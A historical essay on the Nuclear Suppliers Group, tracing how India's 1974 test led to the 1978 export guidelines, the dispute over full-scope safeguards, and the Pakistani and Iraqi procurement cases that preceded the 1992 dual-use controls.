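# The Nuclear Suppliers Group: from India's 1974 test to the 1992 dual-use controls

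## India's 1974 test and the nuclear trade rules of the time

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of states that export nuclear goods and agree by consensus on the conditions they attach to sales. Seven governments founded it after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The group published its first guidelines in 1978, went more than thirteen years without a plenary meeting, and in 1992 extended its controls to dual-use items, which are ordinary industrial goods that can also be used in a nuclear weapons programme. The guidelines are not binding in international law, and each member applies them through its own export licences.

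The NSG is a supplier cartel in the sense that its members agree on terms of sale so that buyers cannot play them off against one another, though its aim is to limit the spread of weapons, not to raise prices. Such a cartel can only work if buyers need something that few others sell, which in the nuclear case is fissile material or the facilities to make it.

### Fissile material and how states get it

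In a nuclear explosion, neutrons split heavy atomic nuclei, and each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei, all in about a millionth of a second. Very few materials can sustain this chain reaction. Weapon builders use two, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for one bomb. Without such material, a state cannot build a bomb even if it has a good design. The other parts of a weapon (conventional explosives, electronics, precision metalwork) come from ordinary industry, and much of the physics has been in the open literature for decades.

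Neither material occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. The same kind of plant can do both, and enriching uranium to fuel grade takes more than half the work needed to reach weapon grade.

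Reprocessing is the other route, as Stewart (2025) explains in *Finally a functional regime*, a history of the NSG based on British archives. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, whether or not the operator wants it. Once the operator takes the used fuel rods out, a reprocessing plant dissolves them in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. Rods removed early yield plutonium better suited to weapons.

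Some reactors also need heavy water, in which deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so a reactor can run on natural uranium. According to the Wisconsin Project, an American research group on the spread of weapons, a country with such a reactor did not have to buy enriched uranium and so avoided the peaceful-use and inspection terms that sellers demanded.

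Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a plant's accounts of its nuclear material with what is actually there. Safeguards do not physically prevent diversion, so if inspectors detect it, other governments have to decide what to do.

### A reactor without inspectors

On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme for Asia. According to the summary in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing it, India would provide the site, labour and local materials, and the reactor would be used only for peaceful purposes. The reactor, named CIRUS, was built at Trombay, near Bombay.

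The United States sold India the heavy water, 21 tons in two lots. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the American nuclear agency, set a price of $28 a pound for the second lot of 11 short tons, or about $616,000, after determining that the sale was in the interest of national security. India promised to use the water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", as the State Department (1970) later quoted to its embassy in New Delhi. American documents give two different dates for this contract, 16 March 1956 and 16 March 1960.

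Neither contract gave anyone a right to inspect. Part of the reason is timing: the IAEA came into being only in 1957, so in 1956 there was no international inspectorate to call on. But Canada had a second chance when it negotiated the supply of fuel, and a secret memorandum, the State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), preserves what it did with it. In April 1960 Harry Williamson of the Canadian embassy in Washington let an American official read, but not keep, a letter that Canada had sent to Prime Minister Nehru in February. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself, and count the elements once a year. If Canada asked for a joint audit, the two sides would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian elements, and the letter conceded that this was an impossible task, since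 Indian and Canadian elements would sit in the reactor together and nobody could tell which plutonium came from which. (The Carnegie Endowment (2006) has the United States supplying half of the first fuel load; the letter, which is closer to the event, points to Indian fuel instead.)

The American replied that he thought the Canadians had no safeguards. Williamson, speaking off the record, also disagreed with the terms. Lorne Gray, the head of Canada's state nuclear company, had negotiated them with Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, and the Canadian foreign ministry had found out afterwards. Three days later Williamson defended the terms. He said the 1956 agreement was made before anyone stressed safeguards, so Canada had no basis for adding them. He also said that if Canada had refused the terms, India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it with Indian fuel,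 and Canadian prestige would have suffered if the reactor then failed.

Canada, originally the donor, had come to need the deal. The American official also predicted that other countries would soften their terms if they learned of the letter, and that American manufacturers would then press Washington to do the same. He doubted that the United States could maintain its terms even on enriched uranium, where its position was strongest.

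India accepted inspections at its next reactors, mostly because of money. The French atomic energy commission offered two reactors without safeguards for a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and Bhabha had made clear that he disliked inspection. But India chose the American bid, which required inspections and came with a loan. According to a State Department briefing file, Sisco (1972), in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*, the 1963 terms included enriched fuel for twenty-five years, a loan of about $73 million, and American rights of inspection, which the IAEA took over in January 1971. The first Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan also came under IAEA inspection. In the IAEA agreement for that plant, India pledged peaceful use, and Canada made an identical pledge for Douglas Point, a power station in Canada.

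The United States had meanwhile tried to get the Western sellers to agree on a common system. India's search for a power reactor prompted the first meeting of what became the Western Suppliers Group, but as Stewart recounts, France insisted on deciding case by case and the sellers did not agree on one. By the early 1970s India therefore had IAEA inspectors at its power reactors in Tarapur and Rajasthan but not at its research reactors. Of the research reactors, APSARA and ZERLINA could make only small amounts of plutonium, but CIRUS could make large amounts and did not depend on foreign enriched fuel.

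### The explosion of 18 May 1974

India separated plutonium from CIRUS fuel in its own reprocessing plant at Trombay. Shortly after eight in the morning on 18 May 1974, Indian scientists and army engineers set off a plutonium device about a hundred metres under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The test is widely known as Smiling Buddha, after the coded message reportedly used to tell Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that it had succeeded.

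Two hours later, Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh called in the American chargé d'affaires, who reported the meeting the same day (Schneider, in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*). Singh described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion, an experiment to keep India abreast of a technology useful for mining and earth moving, and said that India remained absolutely committed to avoiding military uses. The chargé replied that the United States did not believe anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one.

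Estimates of the yield range from 8 to 12 kilotons of TNT equivalent. Raja Ramanna and R. Chidambaram, two of the scientists behind the device, gave the higher figure at an IAEA meeting in January 1975. The Nuclear Museum, an American history site, gives the lower one, which is roughly half the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Ramanna later admitted that the device "was a bomb" and "not all that peaceful".

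India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them or any other nuclear explosive. Singh told the chargé that India had not joined because it opposed discrimination against non-nuclear powers. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, so India could have joined only by permanently renouncing such devices. Because the treaty did not bind India, the legal question was what "peaceful purposes" meant in the supply contracts.

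The United States read those words as excluding every explosion, and had told the Indian Atomic Energy Commission so in writing on 16 November 1970. It argued that the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive was indistinguishable from that of a weapon, so developing one amounted to developing the other, and that using CIRUS plutonium for such an explosive would breach the terms on which India had received the heavy water. Canada took the same position. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, includes a Canadian account of Prime Minister Trudeau's direct warning to India, after it had stopped publishing figures on its plutonium production, that Canadian plutonium must not go into any kind of nuclear device.

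India held that using a nuclear explosion to dig a canal or a reservoir was a peaceful purpose. This view was less unusual in 1970 than it seems now, because the United States and the Soviet Union both ran programmes of nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Article V of the NPT also promises members the benefits of such explosions, with the nuclear-weapon states carrying them out. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports from the declassified papers that Indian officials answered the American note by insisting on wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

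The Carnegie Endowment account states that India "cheated on its commitments", and Ramanna's admission supports that view of what the device was for. American diplomats were more hesitant at the time. Their second cable of 18 May, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), noted that India did not share their interpretation of the contract, reviewed its public statements on nuclear explosives, and found "no dissimulation". Washington later examined whether American heavy water had helped to make the plutonium, but a "conclusive answer was not possible", according to the Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*; CIRUS had also held heavy water from India and a third country. The fairest judgment is probably that the suppliers had accepted a promise whose meaning was openly disputed from 1970 at the latest, with no inspector to establish what happened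 to the plutonium, and had kept supplying India anyway.

The United States also had few ways to punish India. The legal annex in the Sisco file, written two years before the test, identified withholding enriched uranium from Tarapur as the one step within the nuclear agreements likely to have a significant impact. But India might then refuse to pay the $73 million it owed on the loan and another $15 million for fuel, and France or the Soviet Union might supply the uranium instead. In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* still favored confronting India over CIRUS, because other would-be nuclear states were watching, but only after Washington had secured fresh assurances about Tarapur. Canada did cut off nuclear cooperation, but the Soviet Union then supplied the reactor fuel and equipment that Canada had stopped providing, according to the National Security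 Archive's account of Hungarian diplomatic files.

### The export rules in force

The NPT, in force since 1970, contained the only general rule on nuclear exports. Article III.2 bars members from providing two classes of goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is subject to safeguards. The first is the material itself, which includes "source" material such as natural uranium and "special fissionable material" such as plutonium and enriched uranium. The second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material.

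The treaty does not define these terms, and exporters read them differently. A pump or a steel vessel may be specially designed for a reactor, or may simply fit one. In 1971 a number of NPT members set up a committee in Vienna to settle such questions, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. What the Zangger Committee produced was a trigger list, so called because the export of anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a Polish ambassador who later chaired the NSG, thought the committee's conditions of supply perhaps more important than the list. They applied to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT:

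- The buyer gives an assurance that it will not use the goods for a nuclear explosion.
- The goods, and any listed nuclear material that comes out of using them, go under IAEA safeguards.
- The buyer re-exports listed goods only to a country that meets the same two conditions.

The IAEA published the list and the conditions in September 1974 as a circular, INFCIRC/209. Strulak calls them the first major agreement on rules for nuclear exports. The committee had agreed on the text about two months after the explosion at Pokhran, so at the time of the test, exporters had only the treaty's undefined phrases to guide them.

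These conditions would have addressed both weaknesses in the 1956 sale of CIRUS. The first explicitly bans explosions, so a buyer could not argue that blasting a canal was a peaceful use. The second requires inspections of the reactor and its plutonium. But the conditions did not apply to old contracts, and they left three gaps in the rules for new ones.

France was the largest. It had refused to sign the NPT and did not sit on the Zangger Committee, yet it sold reactors and reprocessing plants. An American interagency report of March 1974, two months before the test, warned that other suppliers might not keep to the committee's recommendations if they feared that France would "undercut them" by selling listed goods without safeguards. The report is among the papers in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014),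 which show how the American secretary of state later brought France into the new suppliers' group. Stewart quotes Charles Van Doren, one of the American officials involved, telling the British that broader wording might have been wiser, because the committee had tied its rules to the NPT and so made them unacceptable to France.

The rules also did not cover know-how. Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers material and equipment, and the trigger list did the same. A company could pass on the drawings for an enrichment or reprocessing plant and train the engineers, and safeguards were not required if the buyer then built the plant from parts that were not on the list.

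The remaining gap was that a buyer outside the NPT could keep its other plants uninspected. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joined the treaty accepted full-scope safeguards, which covered all its nuclear activities. A state outside it accepted safeguards only on what it imported and on the material produced from those imports. It could buy an inspected reactor, learn from running it, and build another without inspections. India was already doing something close to this. The Carnegie Endowment notes that many of India's reactors draw on Canadian technology and designs. On the day of the test, the State Department's intelligence bureau told Kissinger that India had two large unsafeguarded reactors under construction, which could eventually produce enough plutonium for 50 to 70 nuclear weapons.

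## What the diplomatic records show: the London talks and the 1978 guidelines

Any common export policy needed France, whose absence was the largest gap in the existing rules. American and British officials spent August 1974 to April 1975 persuading the French government to join one, and their declassified papers record the terms on which it agreed.

### Kissinger's choice of a small meeting

On 2 August 1974 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told his staff to go ahead with a suppliers' project, starting with Moscow and Paris. But he said that no new nuclear power would threaten the United States before it threatened fifty other countries, and he did not want Americans to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote".

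According to William Burr's account in the National Security Archive collection, two advisers later that month offered Kissinger a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states and a large, well-publicised conference with many others. He chose the small meeting, which excluded the buyers, probably because a few big sellers would be easier to manage and more likely to agree.

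Washington invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did not yet export much, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and could become a large seller. With the invitation went a five-point paper, which Stewart sets out from the American note. Suppliers would:

- sell to non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use;
- sell only under IAEA safeguards, which would also cover nuclear material produced with the goods;
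- show special restraint in supplying weapons-grade material and enrichment or reprocessing technology;
- require physical protection of materials and plants;
- perhaps set stringent conditions on sensitive exports to places where they would add to the risk of conflict.

By 21 December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had accepted. West Germany would come "if all key suppliers" did, which meant France, and Japan had not replied. American officials thought neither would join without the French. Commercial rivalry probably explains much of the German position. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) reports that the French share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 percent in 1965–69 to 18 percent in 1975–79, while the West German share rose from 7.5 to 20 percent. If Bonn had accepted strict conditions and Paris had not,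 a buyer who disliked inspections could have bought a French plant instead.

### France's terms

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons than his predecessors, and he wanted better relations with Washington. But his Gaullist prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and the French atomic energy commission favoured exports, so Giscard could not appear to take American orders. When he met President Ford in Martinique in December 1974, he agreed "in principle" to take part, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He was wary of the mechanism because of CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies controlled exports to communist countries and could veto one another's sales.

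French officials did not object to peaceful-use agreements or IAEA safeguards on the goods sold. A British briefing catalogued as *Page 16 from FCO 66751* (2023) records that they opposed safeguards on a buyer's entire fuel cycle and were wary of special rules for unstable regions. But they were interested in safeguards on plants that a buyer later built from supplied designs. *Pages 39-40 from FCO 66751* (2023) records that the Americans hoped to meet in February 1975 and suggested Paris, but the French proposed London instead.

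Foreign Minister Jean Sauvagnargues set out the French terms on 7 April 1975. The group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential. According to Sarkar, France also insisted that each government alone would be responsible for carrying out the decisions, that any government could leave the group at will, and that the group must not hamper French exports to the communist world.

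Kissinger's answer is in the State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975), a telegram to the Paris embassy. He accepted "common agreement", confidential and informal meetings, and the absence of any institution to enforce decisions. On earlier contracts, he conceded slightly less than France had asked. He wrote that decisions should not be retroactive "as a general rule", but that "specific situations" might warrant special consideration. This reservation had practical importance because France had signed a contract four months earlier to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant.

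Because the rules required consensus, they could go no further than the least willing member would accept. When French officials remarked that the result would be "the least common denominator", George Vest, the American official in charge of the talks, replied that this was "the nature of such activities". Burr concludes that Washington had no choice, which seems right if West Germany and Japan would otherwise have stayed away.

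Historians know the French side mostly at second hand. Since July 2008 French law has closed government records on nuclear matters indefinitely. Sarkar draws on some French diplomatic papers, but much of the evidence about what the French government wanted comes from what its officials chose to tell the Americans and the British.

### The first meeting, in April 1975

The seven governments first met in London on 23 April 1975. Many accounts nevertheless date the group to November. The likely reason is that Kissinger's letter called the April session "exploratory" and looked forward to "an eventual conference" within a few months. Further meetings followed in June, September and November, and it was in November that the suppliers finished negotiating their guidelines, as Springsteen (1975), in *Nuclear Suppliers Guidelines*, reported to the White House. An account that starts from the agreed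 text therefore starts in November. (Burr gives 25 April for the first meeting, but the American documents from that spring have the 23rd.)

No American record of the April session has surfaced, but *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, written by two members of the National Security Council staff, summarised it for Kissinger. The seven broadly agreed that a buyer should promise not to make explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on the goods, protect them physically, and pass them on only under the same conditions. They differed over enrichment and reprocessing. France did not object to multinational ownership of such plants, but it refused to make their sale depend on safeguards over the buyer's whole fuel cycle. West Germany generally sided with France. Whatever their own views, the others would not accept conditions stricter than France's, so France did not need to use a veto.

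### The guidelines, clause by clause

The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) reproduces the text's sixteen clauses, which apply to exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined the NPT. France had asked for confirmation of this because it did not want to single out states that, like itself, had stayed outside the treaty.

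Clause 2 requires a formal government assurance "explicitly excluding uses which would result in any nuclear explosive device". Clause 3 requires physical protection at levels agreed by the seller and buyer, and makes the buyer's government responsible for it. Clause 4 allows suppliers to transfer items on the trigger list only under IAEA safeguards, and to make exceptions only after consulting one another. The list mostly follows the Zangger Committee's and has thresholds for bulk materials. The threshold for heavy water is 200 kilograms of deuterium per country per year, or about one ton of heavy water. The United States had sold India many times that amount for CIRUS.

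Clause 6 is the main advance on the Zangger rules, because it covers know-how. A state that buys an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, must also accept safeguards on plants of the same type that it builds itself. Proving that a plant is a copy would be hard, so the suppliers agreed that if a country imports a gas centrifuge enrichment plant, any other centrifuge plant it starts up over at least the next twenty years is presumed to be a copy. The rule would not catch an enrichment plant that used a different process. It also defines "technology" as technical data in physical form, such as drawings, which leaves out what an engineer has learned on the job.

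The clauses on enrichment and reprocessing are softer. Under Clause 7, suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants, technology and weapons-usable material, but they are not prohibited from selling them. They should also encourage buyers to accept supplier involvement or multinational plants as an alternative to purely national ones. The United States had wanted supplier involvement to be mandatory, but settled for encouragement after strong opposition. Clause 8 is firmer, requiring the buyer of an enrichment plant to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. Under Clause 9, suppliers should seek a say over the reprocessing and storage of weapons-usable material "whenever appropriate and practicable".

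Under Clause 10, a buyer that retransfers listed goods must obtain from the recipient the same assurances it gave the supplier. For sensitive plants, heavy water and weapons-usable material, it also needs the original supplier's consent. A supplier could abuse this right, for example by refusing consent to protect its own sales. According to *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023), a working group discussed this in London in December 1975 and agreed that suppliers should not use the consent requirement for commercial advantage.

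Under clause 14, suppliers consult on sensitive cases "as each deems appropriate". If a buyer explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, they consult promptly, avoid undermining one another's measures in the meantime, and should then agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear supplies. After India's test, by contrast, the Soviet Union had stepped in as a supplier when Canada cut India off. Clause 16 requires unanimous consent for any change to the guidelines, so the unanimity France had set as a condition for attending the talks also applied to every later revision.

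### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

Clause 4 requires safeguards on the items sold, whereas Canada wanted them on all of the buyer's nuclear activities. For example, if a state outside the NPT bought a power reactor whose fuel yields 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and had also built a small reactor of its own that yields 10 kilograms, clause 4 would require safeguards only on the purchased reactor. Canada's approach would cover both.

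Under clause 4, inspectors monitor the imported reactor, its fuel and its 200 kilograms of plutonium, but they have no right to enter the home-built reactor. About 95 percent of the country's plutonium is under safeguards, but the remaining 10 kilograms a year are enough for a bomb or two. The state can also send engineers who trained at the imported reactor to work at the home-built one. If it builds a copy of the imported reactor, clause 6 does not cover the copy, because the rule on copies does not extend to reactors.

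Under full-scope safeguards, the seller refuses the sale unless the state opens both reactors and all its other nuclear facilities and materials to inspection. The state must choose between buying the power station and keeping its plutonium uninspected. It can still cheat by hiding a plant, but it can no longer openly run one that is closed to inspectors.

The dispute over full-scope safeguards came to a head at the September 1975 meeting, which *September 16-17 Nuclear Suppliers' Meeting* (Vest, 1975) covers. The French called such safeguards "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", which France had refused to accept for itself. That summer, the British had counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and two more that would follow if France agreed.

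The U.S. Embassy London's *French-U.S. Consultations on Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1975) describes France's substitute, a "contamination principle" under which safeguards would cover any material produced in exported facilities. The French called it "the practical equivalent" of the Canadian proposal, but in the example the two are not equivalent. The French principle covers the 200 kilograms, which clause 4 already covers, but not the other 10 as long as the state keeps the two streams apart. In August, British officials had considered a stronger version, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. They hoped that France would dislike this almost as much and would settle for full-scope safeguards only on buyers of sensitive technology.

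In a second memorandum with the same title, Elliott and Lodal argued to Kissinger that the United States should not push harder. It could probably isolate France and West Germany, they wrote, but its nuclear exports gave it little leverage over either. The United States had also promised France not to isolate it, and more pressure might make the talks collapse.

Canada gave way. *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023) shows that in October the British and Americans thought the Canadians would probably accept a compromise wording if France stated its own position separately. Prime Minister Trudeau was still unhappy, and over lunch that month he complained to Kissinger about the "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and wanted to keep selling. In November a British compromise pleased nobody, and France conceded only that the group might consider the matter again. That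 concession appears to survive as clause 5, under which suppliers will reconsider their safeguards requirements "whenever appropriate".

Britain tried again in November 1976, proposing that suppliers make safeguards on a country's nuclear activities a condition of supply. Ford had just lost the election to Jimmy Carter, and *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023) reports that the American delegates could not agree to anything until the new administration took office. Carter's diplomats then pressed for the rule, which Kissinger had not done. France and West Germany still refused, and France talked of withdrawing. Several members adopted the rule on their own. Strulak lists Canada in 1976, Sweden in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978.

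### The sales to Pakistan and Brazil

Two contracts with countries outside the NPT tested the guidelines almost at once. In December 1974 the French firm SGN had agreed to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. In June 1975, two months after the first London meeting, West Germany signed an agreement with Brazil for at least eight reactors, along with plants for the complete fuel cycle, including enrichment. Sarkar puts its value at 10 to 12 billion marks, the largest export order West Germany had ever won.

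Elliott and Lodal warned Kissinger before the September meeting that the agreement then taking shape would permit both sales. In March 1976 Sauvagnargues made the same argument in reply to an American protest. He said that the Pakistani sale was in keeping with the London principles and that he saw no reason not to sign the remaining agreements, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). He had a good case on the text, since Pakistan had accepted IAEA safeguards on the plant and clause 7 called only for restraint.

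French policy still changed. Two White House aides, Elliott and Marcum (1976), passed on a report that France had decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology. In January 1976, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant under American pressure. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more such plants, and according to Stewart, it told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the contract. France had earlier told Washington that it would not obstruct American pressure on Pakistan. If Pakistan withdrew, France would not have to compensate its own industry or appear to have yielded.

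Sarkar attributes France's change of course to a series of bargains between Washington and Paris. In May 1976, for instance, Kissinger advised Ford to let an American company sell France an advanced computer for its nuclear weapons programme, and wrote that this "could facilitate French cooperation" on tighter supplier rules. His advice is good evidence of what he hoped for but weaker evidence of why France changed course, since relations between the two countries were improving anyway and Giscard had his own reasons for the change. Washington had less to offer Bonn, where several ministries and firms backed exports. West Germany stopped new sales of reprocessing plants in June 1977 but defended its contract with Brazil.

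It is hard to say how much the guidelines themselves contributed, because diplomatic papers record what sellers agreed to do but not whether any buyer ended up with less. In *Nuclear Suppliers Status Report*, Vest (1976) told Kissinger that the guidelines closed "many of the loopholes" in earlier agreements and put France and West Germany on record as restricting sensitive technology. He added that the guidelines could not prevent "indigenous" development. Vest had negotiated the text and was judging promises that were a few weeks old.

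### Publication and the charge of a secret cartel

In November 1975 the seven founders agreed to enlarge the group. Vest (1976) reported in *London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* that five more countries attended in June 1976. By September 1977 the group had fifteen members, having added Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The founders considered inviting Australia as a uranium producer but did not, because they would then have had to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon. They also discussed bringing in customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision.

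At the September 1977 meeting the fifteen agreed to publish the guidelines, because exporting companies needed to know the rules and press leaks had already made secrecy awkward. The State Department was reluctant to publish guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards, but it wanted to dispel talk in the Third World of a "secret cartel". The members sent the text to the IAEA on 11 January 1978, and the agency issued it in February as INFCIRC/254. In their covering letters, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted that they did not yet have the laws to apply the technology clauses in full, and the Soviet Union said it would keep working for full-scope safeguards.

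Before the group first met, France foresaw that the suppliers would be accused of acting as a cartel. According to the National Security Archive collection, French diplomats told the Americans that they feared being seen to "gang up" with other sellers on states outside the NPT, and even on some inside it. Iran, Brazil, Yugoslavia and other developing countries later said that the suppliers were violating Article IV of the NPT, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons, although Brazil had not signed the treaty. Strulak writes that critics in the Third World saw "discriminatory political and commercial motives and practices". India had made a similar complaint about the NPT itself on the day of its test.

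The suppliers replied that common conditions stop any seller from winning orders by being lax. In most of their letters to the IAEA, they wrote of the need to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition", and French officials had defended harmonised rules in much the same terms in 1975. One such case followed India's test. Canada and the United States refused to license compressors for an Indian heavy-water plant, and Borsig, a West Berlin firm that made the same type, then won West German approval to supply them in July 1975. Bonn withheld the licence the next year, after American pressure.

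This reply answers the charge of profiteering well, since the guidelines do not fix prices or divide up markets. It is a weaker answer to a buyer that joined the NPT, accepted inspections everywhere and still could not buy an enrichment plant because suppliers were exercising restraint. It also does not explain why the rules bound only buyers without nuclear weapons. Japan and Canada had wanted the guidelines to apply to all states, according to *Pages 44-47 from FCO 66758* (2023), but Britain, for one, had aimed in the talks to protect its status as a nuclear-weapon state. Restraint also affected some sellers more than others. West German firms attracted customers by offering technology, training and finance along with their reactors, so a rule against selling sensitive technology took away part of what made them competitive.

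## What procurement and inspection records show: Pakistan, Iraq and the 1992 dual-use controls

The NSG held no plenary between its meeting of 20–21 September 1977 and March 1991, when its members met in The Hague. In that period, Pakistan and Iraq went to Western firms for much of the equipment they needed to enrich uranium. Export files and inspection reports describe some of these purchases in detail, including how the buyers got around the trigger list.

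### Why the group stopped meeting

Stewart traces the break to France and to a change of priorities in Washington. France still refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. The Carter administration was most concerned about reprocessing, and in the spring of 1977 it proposed a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the American official responsible for non-proliferation, reported opposition to holding another suppliers' meeting before the study ended. He later told Stewart that the study had kicked the full-scope question "into the long grass".

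Nye also foresaw that publishing the guidelines would let France argue that the group had finished its work. In May 1978 French officials told the British that they would not block an autumn meeting if the others wanted one, but that a meeting would revive the complaint that suppliers were ganging up. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union had wanted to continue. When the study ended in the early 1980s without finding a technical way to make reprocessing safe from misuse, still nobody called a meeting.

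Strulak, who attended meetings in both the 1970s and the 1990s, blamed commercial interest. Some suppliers, which he did not name, did not want stricter conditions of sale than those of 1977, and attempts in the mid-1980s to reopen the question of full-scope safeguards failed. He thought the Cold War could hardly be the cause, since both sides had governments in the group and tried to revive it.

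These explanations are compatible. France objected to full-scope safeguards on principle, because they resembled the NPT, which it had refused to sign. West Germany had ratified the NPT in 1975 and had no such objection, so commerce is probably why it did not require full-scope safeguards of its customers until 1990.

Carlton Thorne, the American official who later chaired the working group on dual-use goods, disputed that the lack of meetings did any harm. In a speech published by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1997), he argued that members could not have agreed on any major improvement, so further meetings would only have "solidified its earlier shortcomings". He also pointed out that the guidelines stayed in use. Governments applied them through their own export licences, and a state could adhere simply by writing to the IAEA. According to the list of letters in the Federation of American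 Scientists' *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, twelve more states did so: Australia in 1978, Finland in 1980 and the other ten between September 1984 and August 1990.

The Zangger Committee, meanwhile, kept its own trigger list up to date. A British-led review of the gas centrifuge entry finished in 1984, a US-led review of the reprocessing entry in 1985, and a Soviet-led review of the entry on another enrichment method in 1990. But the committee was bound by the NPT's wording, so it could not list dual-use goods. When its experts came across such goods, they put them on what they called a "second track" and urged governments to do their best to control them, an approach Carlton Thorne called ineffective.

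### Pakistan's inverters

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at very high speed. Its motor needs alternating current at a much higher frequency than the mains supply, and a device called an inverter provides it. Inverters also drive lifts and many kinds of factory machinery, but only some inverters reach the frequencies centrifuges need.

Pakistan got the designs for such centrifuges from A. Q. Khan, who had obtained them through his work for the European enrichment company URENCO. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the programme, and by 1977 he was buying parts from URENCO's European suppliers. According to Stewart, Britain learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, and concluded from this that it was building a centrifuge plant.

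Britain took about two years to respond with an export control. A British official said in January 1979 that treating every order for "grey area" goods as sensitive would badly hurt British exports, but that accepting every plausible explanation would let some of the goods go to weapons programmes. The Department of Trade had made the same complaint in October 1978, when it agreed to control inverters only because it saw no other practicable way to stop the sale. It assumed that the government would refuse a licence only when the inverters could drive centrifuges and probably would.

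A British ban on inverter exports would achieve little if Pakistan could buy the same device elsewhere, so Britain approached other governments individually. It began with five countries that it believed made suitable inverters: the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. It then approached six that might be able to make them: Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy. It did not approach others, including the Soviet Union, China, India, Israel and Brazil, which it thought could make them if they wished. Some governments adopted controls, but slowly and unevenly, and Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

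Stewart concludes that the group would probably have coordinated such controls if it had gone on meeting. His conclusion is supported by the fact that ten of the eleven governments Britain approached, all but Austria, had already adopted the guidelines. But British officials had a reason to avoid the group even if it had been active. They mainly wanted to keep Pakistan from moving closer to Moscow, and they did not want to give the Soviet Union a chance to exploit the affair. France also preferred informal approaches. A regular plenary might therefore have been more useful for agreeing a general list of dual-use goods, which need not name any country, than for handling Pakistan.

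### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969 and had accepted full-scope safeguards. IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the facilities they saw took up not much more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq on 3 April 1991 to declare all its nuclear-weapons material and equipment, and gave the IAEA much wider powers to look for them. Leslie Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, described the search as one of the chief inspectors. (He is not the Carlton Thorne of the suppliers' working group.)

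The first team, in May, found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said made transformers, the inspectors noticed that the electrical supply was far larger than a transformer factory would need. In June, Iraqi guards stopped the second team at the gates of a military camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment, including huge magnets for electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned.

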